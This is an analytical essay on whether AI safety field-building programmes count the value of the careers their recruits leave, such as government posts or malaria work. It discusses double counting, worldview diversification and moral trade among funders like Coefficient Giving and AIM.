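A new official can take a long time to become as useful as the last one, even with the same qualifications. Much of an official's value comes from knowing which committee must approve a decision, which lawyers are likely to object, and whom to call when two departments disagree. Horizon gives its fellows about three months of part-time training on subjects such as how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. That covers the basics but can't replace ten years of working with the same colleagues. If a health official's successor needs two extra months to get a vaccine contract signed during an outbreak, the losses could far exceed a year's salary.

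Security clearance can add to the delay. AISI requires a basic security check for everyone, prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorism check, and asks for a higher level of clearance for its director. A successor who hasn't passed the necessary check can't do the classified part of the job, so there are far fewer possible successors than qualified people. If an AI safety organisation recruits several people with high clearance from one small team, the team may have nobody left who can do the classified work.

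Officials with technical skills may be easier to replace than others. Brookings, an American think tank, describes how agencies have spent more than a decade developing quicker ways to hire technologists. These include hiring some of them directly, offering fixed-term posts and sharing lists of approved applicants. An agency may have to use the ordinary process to replace a vaccine procurement specialist with no AI skills, which could take longer than replacing a data scientist.

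Some officials think they can do more outside government. Dean Ball, an adviser who worked on the White House's AI plan, left in 2025 to rejoin the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan* reports that Ball didn't think he was the best person to carry out the plan and expected to contribute more from outside. If he was right, his departure made room for somebody better suited to the work, and O was small or negative. But that is his own view of one move, and a think tank can't order an agency to do anything.

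Officials who leave government can also return. Fall worked at the Office of Naval Research, the Department of Energy and the White House, then spent three years at the non-profit MITRE before returning to run CAISI. But an official who gives up a clearance and a permanent post may find it harder to go back than a political appointee, who is used to changing jobs when the administration changes.

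AI safety programmes do recruit people from government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's three-month fellowship invites applicants from government, industry and think tanks, according to the call reposted by Opportunities for Africans. Nobody seems to have published how many officials have moved into AI safety through such programmes, or how long they stay. Linos and colleagues traced careers using a database of public professional profiles, and researchers could use the same method to follow people who leave government for AI safety organisations.

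### Officials who had already lost their jobs

Cuts to the American government since 2025 have weakened the argument that AI safety is drawing talent away from it. Lawfare reports that the Biden administration had hired 250 AI specialists by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 between September 2024 and September 2025. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025), published in TIME, cites an estimate by Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped to hire about 250 AI experts, that only about 10% of them, or roughly 25 people, were still in the federal government. Her estimate is rough, since she had resigned 23 days into the new administration.

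Suppose AI safety organisations later hired 20 of the 225 who had left. A count of former officials in AI safety would rise by 20, but none of those hires would have taken anyone from the federal government. If ten would otherwise have joined software companies and ten state governments, the public sector would have lost ten people, all from state governments.

This applies only to people who had already lost their posts. What government loses when someone leaves during a round of cuts is less clear. If an agency must cut a fixed number of staff, a volunteer who leaves for AI safety saves a colleague's job. If the volunteer's work was worth 10 units a year and the colleague's is worth 7, O is only 3. But if the agency dismisses everyone in a category, the departure saves nobody's job. The February 2025 plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology,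 CAISI's parent body, was closer to the second case. A more senior official who left the institute that month might not have saved any of those jobs, and the institute would have lost the official as well.

Cuts can make the remaining officials more valuable. Axios' *Cuts drain federal government of technical expertise* (2025) describes scientists who stayed in their agencies trying to do more with fewer resources, while early retirements and job cuts reached the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A team that has lost half its epidemiologists will find it harder to cover for the next one who leaves. Replacing those who leave may also become harder. Deirdre Mulligan, who ran the White House's national AI office under Biden, expected the dismissals to make many experts hesitate to work for government, according to Quartz's *Trump pushed out AI experts despite saying he wants to advance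 AI*. In April 2025 the administration told agencies to recruit people with AI experience, some of whom would do the same work as the people it had just dismissed.

By 2026 Horizon was recruiting experienced people for a second programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, to work on AI security in the executive branch as soon as possible. The call for applicants, reposted by Opportunity Desk, cites a shortage of government staff who understand AI and cybersecurity. Some of the money for AI safety field-building may therefore be paying to rebuild expertise that the government had recently dismissed. These cuts don't reduce the loss to government when the field recruits a British official, or an American official who would otherwise have kept their job.

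### Officials whom AI safety turns away

AI safety employers may not always want the people they could recruit from government. One person moving into the field had spent more than 20 years in public health, mostly in American federal, state and local government. They wrote that several people had told them former government employees were a poor fit because they were too rigid and attached to rules. The writer thought this was wrong about public health, where people often have to make decisions about new problems with too little information or money. The writer also noticed that many jobs asked for start-up experience, though people learn the same skills elsewhere.

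This is one person's account, and the remarks came up in general conversations and discussions of particular projects, not in decisions about specific jobs. AISI and Horizon clearly value government experience, but the account suggests that some organisations turn away experienced officials they could use, which would reduce both the loss to government and the gain to AI safety.

Officials who apply to AI safety organisations while still in post usually carry on working if they are rejected, so government loses little beyond the hours they spent on applications. The outcome is worse when an official resigns first and then spends a year looking for work. If nobody in AI safety hires them, the field gains nothing, but their old department has lost them just as it would have if they had got the job.

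## Is the loss counted the same way in every direction?

Other fields draw people from elsewhere, as AI safety does. Charities hire from health ministries, biosecurity hires doctors, and some people leave AI safety for other work. Someone who calls the losses one-sided might mean that more people move into AI safety than out of it, that other fields suffer more from each departure, or that AI safety programmes ignore the work lost in the fields they recruit from while other recruiters count it. Any of these could be true without the others. If ten people moved each way and every departure did the same harm, AI safety programmes could still be the only ones not to count that harm.

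### Do people move equally in both directions?

Nobody seems to have counted moves between causes in either direction. Surveys of effective altruists show opinion shifting towards AI, but people whose opinions shift may not change jobs. Recruitment spending is another rough guide, and Coefficient Giving pays for recruitment into both AI safety and global health.

Coefficient Giving's Effective Giving & Careers fund supports organisations that help people donate more or find more useful work, in global health and several other causes. The funder's *Going Bigger* (2026) reports that the fund has made over 60 grants since 2022, totalling more than $30 million. Careers organisations make up around 20% of the portfolio, according to the funder's call for applications, *RFP on Effective Careers*, so they had probably received something like $6 million in four years. The funder's capacity-building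 team, which works mostly on AI, gave away over $150 million in 2025 alone.

The gap may be narrowing. The careers call drew 474 applications, though the team had estimated only a 25% chance of getting more than 40. In *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), Coefficient Giving announced about $13 million for 28 organisations, well above the $5 million it had first expected to spend. The comparison also exaggerates the imbalance, because health ministries, universities and aid agencies recruit health workers with their own money.

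A field with too few people for the size of its problem should be drawing people away from other work, so if more people move into AI safety than out of it, that isn't evidence of a mistake.

The number who move also depends on how many jobs each field can offer. *Building backwards*, a 2024 talk about the strategy of Ambitious Impact (AIM), which trains people to found charities, calls this a career's absorbency. Thousands of talented people apply to found charities with AIM, but it can't start thousands of charities. Global health loses much less when AI safety recruits someone AIM has turned away than when it recruits a founder whose charity is already running.

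### Does each field lose the same from one departure?

An equal exchange of people could still hurt one field more than the other, since specialists in a small field such as biosecurity are harder to replace. Animal welfare is short of both money and people. *Effective animal advocacy bottlenecks surveys* covered leaders and hiring managers at animal charities, and separately researchers, grantmakers and others who support the movement. Both groups named lack of funding as a key bottleneck, with a lack of qualified applicants not far behind. A charity with both shortages can make good use of the salary it saves when a campaigner leaves, but may struggle to find a successor.

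Treating every field alike therefore means applying the same formula to each, even though the results will differ. Suppose a programme instead deducts a flat 10% from N for every recruit. With N = 10, it deducts 1 unit both for an applicant AIM turned away, whose O might be 0.5, and for a senior biosecurity researcher, whose O might be 8. The flat rate would then greatly undercount the loss to biosecurity.

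### Do other recruiters count the careers people leave?

AIM comes closest to counting this loss. It looks for cost-effective charity ideas, mostly in global health and animal welfare, then trains founders for eight weeks and pairs them up. In Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), AIM's chief executive, Samantha Kagel, said that AIM treats both money and staff as inputs when it estimates what a charity achieves, and asks of the staff, "what could they be doing otherwise?" Kagel called the approach conservative because the same people could be working for other organisations that do a great deal of good.

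Kagel applied similar reasoning to failures. About a quarter of AIM's charities close within two years, and she thought the share could be higher, which is an unusual thing for a recruiter to say publicly. In her view the real failures are charities that continue too long with middling results, because their money and staff could go to better projects.

*Building backwards* applies the same reasoning to individual careers, and also allows for whoever else would have taken the new job. AIM's *Summary of our charities' impact*, published under its former name, Charity Entrepreneurship, estimates that the average co-founder does as much good as someone who gives about $380,000 a year to the most effective charities. AIM has described a similar estimate as the extra good founders do compared with another impactful job, which makes it an estimate of N − O. A single net figure doesn't show how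 much AIM deducted, because $380,000 could be a gross value of $400,000 minus $20,000 or $700,000 minus $320,000.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks. According to the summary, the best third of founders appear to do four times as much good as the average. If that were exact, the best third alone would bring the average to about $507,000, and the other two-thirds would have to average minus $190,000 a year, meaning they would do more good in their old careers. More likely, someone compared the best third with a different figure.

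Other recruiters mostly count the people they place. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps animal charities find staff, reports that it filled 105 roles in five years. It also estimates that it added $2.5 million in counterfactual impact through donations, so it does consider what donors would otherwise have done. Animal Charity Evaluators' review, *Animal Advocacy Careers*, judges it among the most effective charities in its field. Someone comparing animal charities has little reason to ask what a school or hospital lost when one of those 105 people left.

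Coefficient Giving's careers grants have the same gap. The funder judged career advisers and fellowships in Sweden, France, Israel and elsewhere by how many high-impact career transitions they could produce for their budget. Its selection criteria include forecasts of impact, track record and room to grow. They don't include the careers people leave, although a forecast of impact could account for them. In its 2026 plans, it lists how to value different types of career shift as an open question.

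It has made more progress with donations. Ten fundraising organisations it supports moved about $14 million in 2025, and the team adjusted that figure for what donors would have given anyway before estimating the return at about five times the cost. Donations are easier to adjust because the old use and the new use are both measured in dollars.

The evidence from biosecurity is the thinnest. No biosecurity recruiter seems to have published an estimate of what its recruits' old fields lost.

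| Recruiter or funder | Field | Main result reported | Treatment of the old career |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Global health, animal welfare | Good done per founder, in donations | Deducted |
| Animal Advocacy Careers | Animal welfare | Roles filled | Not in the count |
| Coefficient Giving's careers grants | Several causes | Career transitions per unit of budget | An open question |
| MATS | AI safety | Alumni working in the field | Asked about for one winter, not valued |
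| 80,000 Hours | Mostly AI since 2025 | People in new jobs | Sometimes deducted in the past, using guesses |

People who recruit for a cause often don't count the career each recruit gives up. AI safety programmes aren't unusual in this, but the omission still does harm. Suppose 50 people a year move from global health to AI safety, ten move the other way, and every job in either field is worth the same. Recruiters in the two fields report 60 gains in total. AI safety has a net gain of 40 people, global health has a net loss of 40, and the world is no better off. If everyone ignores the losses, the field that recruits most from the others looks best.

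### Two people change places

Priya is an analyst at a malaria charity, and Tomas does similar work at an AI safety institute. They are equally able. An AI safety fellowship persuades Priya to join the institute, and a global health fellowship persuades Tomas to take her old job. Each fellowship cost $50,000, and its organizers report that their field has gained one person. The two fellowships cost $100,000 in total, but each field has as many people as before.

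The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, has made the same point about charities that compete for grants. If Pepsi wins a customer from Coca-Cola, Pepsi's shareholders are better off even though nobody is drinking more cola. But a charity is supposed to increase the total good done, so moving a grant from one capable organisation to another achieves very little.

The exchange could still do some good if Priya and Tomas both suit their new jobs better. But if each normally produces 10 units a year and only half that in the first year of a new job, the exchange loses 10 units and gains nothing, even though both fellowships report a success.

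Even if each fellowship deducts the value of the old career, the problem remains when they disagree about what the careers are worth. For example, the AI safety fellowship might value a year of AI safety work at 10 units and a year of malaria work at 2, while the global health fellowship has the opposite values.

| Whose values | Priya's move to AI safety | Tomas's move to global health | Both moves |
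|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety fellowship | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| Global health fellowship | −8 | +8 | 0 |

The AI safety fellowship sincerely reports a net gain of 8 units from recruiting Priya, and the global health fellowship sincerely reports the same gain from recruiting Tomas. A funder who adds the two reports gets 16, although both fellowships would agree that the exchange achieved nothing overall. If a hundred such pairs swapped every year, both fellowships could keep reporting excellent results.

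Each report is right on its own terms, because the AI safety fellowship didn't cause Tomas to leave, so its report doesn't need to include him. But it is a mistake to add together figures that rest on different values. A funder who pays for both fellowships has caused both moves, and should work out the value of both under one set of values, then under the other.

### Several programmes, one recruit

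Even when reports share the same values, a funder who adds them together can also count the same person more than once. Joey Savoie (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, compared this with an old problem at the World Health Organization, where separate groups estimated the deaths from each disease using their own methods. A staff member found that the deaths they attributed to malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles in one poor country exceeded the country's total deaths.

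Savoie's main example is a donor who gives $1,000 after dealing with four organisations, each of which spent $500 to get the donation. All four report raising two dollars for every dollar spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Savoie thought the same thing happened with careers. The founders of a new charity, Fortify Health, believed it definitely wouldn't have existed without help from Savoie's organisation, Charity Science. The founders, Charity Science and the early donors could therefore each claim full credit for the charity.

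Some readers disagreed about whether this is an error. One pointed out that each claim can be true, because each describes a different hypothetical world in which only one contributor is missing. 80,000 Hours replied that the problem was small in practice, because it rarely claimed credit for more than 30% of a career change and usually assumed it had brought the change forward by six months to four years.

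That reply covers the programmes that discount their claims, but a funder still has to decide which costs to compare with which gains. One commenter imagined two organisations that each spend $6 and together raise $10, which neither could have raised alone. If a donor treats one organisation's spending as given, the other seems to turn $6 into $10, but a donor who funds both spends $12 to raise $10.

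The displaced career makes this worse. Suppose a career adviser and a fellowship each spend $60,000 on a recruit who would not have moved without both. The new career is worth $100,000 and the old one was worth $30,000, so the move gains $70,000. Each programme can claim that whole gain and report a surplus of $10,000, and a funder who adds the reports sees a surplus of $20,000. But the programmes together spent $120,000 to gain $70,000, a loss of $50,000.

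Programmes can also count the same person at different times. Suppose an adviser helped Priya leave a consultancy for the malaria charity in 2024 and claimed 30 years of malaria work. When the AI safety fellowship recruits her in 2027, it claims 27 years of AI safety work. Together they have claimed 57 years from a 30-year career. The adviser should cut its claim to three years, but it will only know to if it keeps in touch with her. Coefficient Giving hopes its careers grantees will produce at least 1,000 career changes a year within three to five years, so this kind of overlap could become more common.

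### A funder with several sets of values

Coefficient Giving funds both sides of an exchange like Priya and Tomas's, and it has deliberately not chosen between their values. Its *Worldview Diversification* explains how it divides resources among worldviews, currently four, which are sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. One favours measurable improvements in people's lives, often in the poorest countries, and another prioritises preventing global catastrophes. A third emphasises scientific and technological progress, and the fourth emphasises animal welfare.

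Coefficient Giving divides its money among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one, without converting their results into a common unit. It accepts that there is a good argument against this. An investor who knew which share would do best would put everything into it, and a donor can't go bankrupt in the way an investor can, so a donor might as well give everything to the option it expects to do the most good. Coefficient Giving answers that it is uncertain about values as well as facts, and more evidence can't settle how much a chicken matters. It also expects each worldview to run out of excellent projects if it gets all the money. It accepts that dividing its money means it will fail to do the most good by any single standard.

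This makes N − O hard to use. You can't subtract malaria work from AI safety work without a common unit, and Coefficient Giving doubts that one exists. Worldview diversification avoids fixed exchange rates like the one the Center for AI Safety suggested. Within global health and wellbeing, Coefficient Giving puts health and income on one scale, so it could value a move from malaria work to lead poisoning work, but it has no such scale for a move from malaria to AI.

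The loss could still be measured in the terms of the field that suffers it, without deciding what AI safety is worth. The imaginary analyst's departure made a $17 million grant budget 1% less effective, so it saved about 40 fewer lives a year. If AI safety programmes recruit three such analysts, the loss is about 120 lives a year. At $4,000 per life saved, global health would need another $480,000 a year to make up for it.

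One reason for a funder like this to track people who move between worldviews is that their moves change a division of resources it chose deliberately. Suppose it gives $100 million a year to each of two causes with 200 skilled staff each, and one cause spends some of its money recruiting 20 people from the other. The funder's money is still split equally, but the staff are now split 220 to 180, which nobody at the funder chose.

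Coefficient Giving also says that supporting several worldviews lets it change direction quickly if its beliefs change. It can redirect money within a year but can't rebuild a team of malaria analysts that fast, so a funder that values flexibility has a particular reason to care about losing people who take a long time to train.

On the other hand, a funder is entitled to decide where its money goes, but not where people work. Priya may have thought hard about AI and changed her mind, and she doesn't owe global health the rest of her career. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for balancing worldviews, so tracking small shifts from an approximate balance may not be useful. It also values the lessons that one field can offer another, and people often bring those lessons with them when they move.

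These objections are strongest for people who would have moved anyway. They are weaker when the funder's grant caused the move, because spending from one part of its budget then reduced what another part could achieve.

### Asking, publishing and looking elsewhere

The easiest remedy is to ask each applicant what they will do if the programme turns them down, and then estimate the value of that alternative. MATS has asked a version of the question, and AIM shows that a recruiter can also make the estimate. The exchange between Priya and Tomas suggests that the recruiter shouldn't make it alone. An AI safety programme could ask a global health funder what a malaria analyst is worth, and a charity incubator could ask an AI safety funder about a researcher.

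Programmes could also publish their results under several sets of values. Suppose three programmes each recruit ten people into AI safety. The first recruits only software engineers whose previous work had no social value, the second recruits only malaria analysts, and the third recruits six engineers and four analysts. The table uses the two fellowships' values from before and adds a set in which AI safety and malaria work are both worth 10.

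| Recruits | AI safety worth 10, malaria 2 | Both worth 10 | AI safety worth 2, malaria 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten engineers | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Six engineers, four analysts | 92 | 60 | −20 |
| Ten analysts | 80 | 0 | −80 |

A funder who cares mainly about AI safety will see little difference between the programmes, while others will care a great deal about where the recruits came from. The DIPYs that 80,000 Hours uses also depend on the views of the person doing the valuing, so someone who doubts that AI is dangerous could put its total near zero.

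The ten engineers are a gain under all three sets of values, which is the best argument for recruiting people who don't already work on important problems. Several of Coefficient Giving's careers grants fund this kind of recruiting. Escape the City, a British career-change platform, and Pivot to Good aim at experienced professionals in business, and the School for Moral Ambition is trying to draw ambitious people away from the usual route into firms such as McKinsey. Coefficient Giving was surprised to find that many of its strongest applications came from organisations well outside effective altruism, so there may be more such people to recruit than funders had assumed.

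Recruits from outside effective altruism can still leave valuable careers, though. The loss depends on the job a person leaves, so a vaccine scientist who has never heard of the movement is as much of a loss to vaccine research as one who attends its conferences.

Some programmes avoid the problem by training people who stay where they are. One of the new grants supports a World Bank fellowship that teaches government managers and analysts, mostly in poorer countries, to use data in their own institutions. Another pays for African professionals to take a part-time, remote master's degree in health economics. An AI safety course for officials who then return to their ministries would similarly take them away from their work only for the hours they spend studying.

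### Compensating the field that loses

If the move is good for AI safety and bad for global health, an AI safety funder could pay global health for its loss. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this moral trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Both think the world is better for it, and the trade is possible only because they disagree about what matters.

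Suppose an AI safety funder thinks Priya's move is worth $500,000 to its cause, and the malaria charity puts its loss at $200,000. If the funder pays the charity $300,000, the funder gains $200,000 and the charity gains $100,000, each by its own values. If the funder thought the move was worth only $150,000, no payment would satisfy both, and the move would be a gain only to people who ignored the charity's loss.

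*Replaceability concerns and possible responses* describes a survey that asked roughly 25 effective altruist organisations how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire. Their answers were very high, but an employer who expected to receive the money would have a reason to exaggerate. The question also assumed that the person would stop working altogether, which is a larger loss than a move to another useful job.

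Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Each side needs to know that the other is keeping its promise, and receipts or money held by a third party can help. It is harder to know whether the other side would have done the same thing without the deal. Priya might have been about to resign, in which case the charity would be collecting money for a loss the fellowship didn't cause. The AI safety funder might have been planning to give the $300,000 to malaria charities anyway. Ord suggests this problem is smallest when the deal covers a short period and the parties know each other well.

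Two teams at the same funder should find it easier to trust each other. But money may not replace what the malaria charity lost. If the charity can't find another analyst at any salary, the AI safety funder would do better to pay for training two new ones. Cash would probably help more in animal welfare, where lack of funding came first in the surveys. Any such scheme would also have to leave Priya free to go, even if the charity isn't satisfied with the compensation.

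A simpler trade needs no payment. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights group and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control group. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam, which they both support. Recruiters who compete for the same undecided graduates are in a similar position. Suppose an AI safety fellowship and a global health fellowship each spend $100,000 on advertising to the same ten people, and five choose each field, just as they would have without the advertising. Both fellowships would do better to spend the money on recruiting from consultancies.

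### Is the accounting worth the trouble?

There is a reasonable case for doing none of this. Field-builders and grantmakers have little time, and Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team has concluded that it used to ask grantees for too much information. The answers would still be guesses, and the deduction would be small for recruits who multiply their impact by ten. The questions might also discourage good applicants, who could take them as a hint to stay in their jobs.

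Counting the loss is only worth paying for if it might change what a funder does. Suppose a review of recruits' old careers would cost $10,000 for a $1 million programme, or 1% of its budget. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the review will lead the funder to a programme that is 50% better, the expected improvement is 2.5%, and the review is worth doing. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected improvement is 0.5%, and it isn't. The review is probably worth doing for a programme that recruits senior public health officials, but probably not for one that recruits undergraduates. A single question on an application form costs so little that it is probably worth asking in both cases.

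A programme that deducts the value of the careers it displaces might look worse to funders if other programmes don't. Suppose an AI safety fellowship and a global health fellowship have the same budget, and each produces careers worth 10 units by displacing careers worth 2. If only the AI safety fellowship deducts the loss, it reports 8 and the other reports 10, and a funder who compares the reports will favour the global health fellowship, even though its net value is also 8. The global health fellowship would be at the same disadvantage if only it deducted the loss.

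Savoie's solution to double counting would help here too. He wanted organisations to publish their methods and use the same ones, and donors to insist on seeing the data before they give. An independent evaluator would be better still, but he expected each evaluation to take months or years, and the results would depend heavily on the evaluator's values. Coefficient Giving is well placed to try the simpler option. It found that careers organisations track their results in very different ways, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards for them. If those standards covered what each person would otherwise have done, and the capacity-building team asked its AI safety grantees the same question, no field would look worse just because it had answered.
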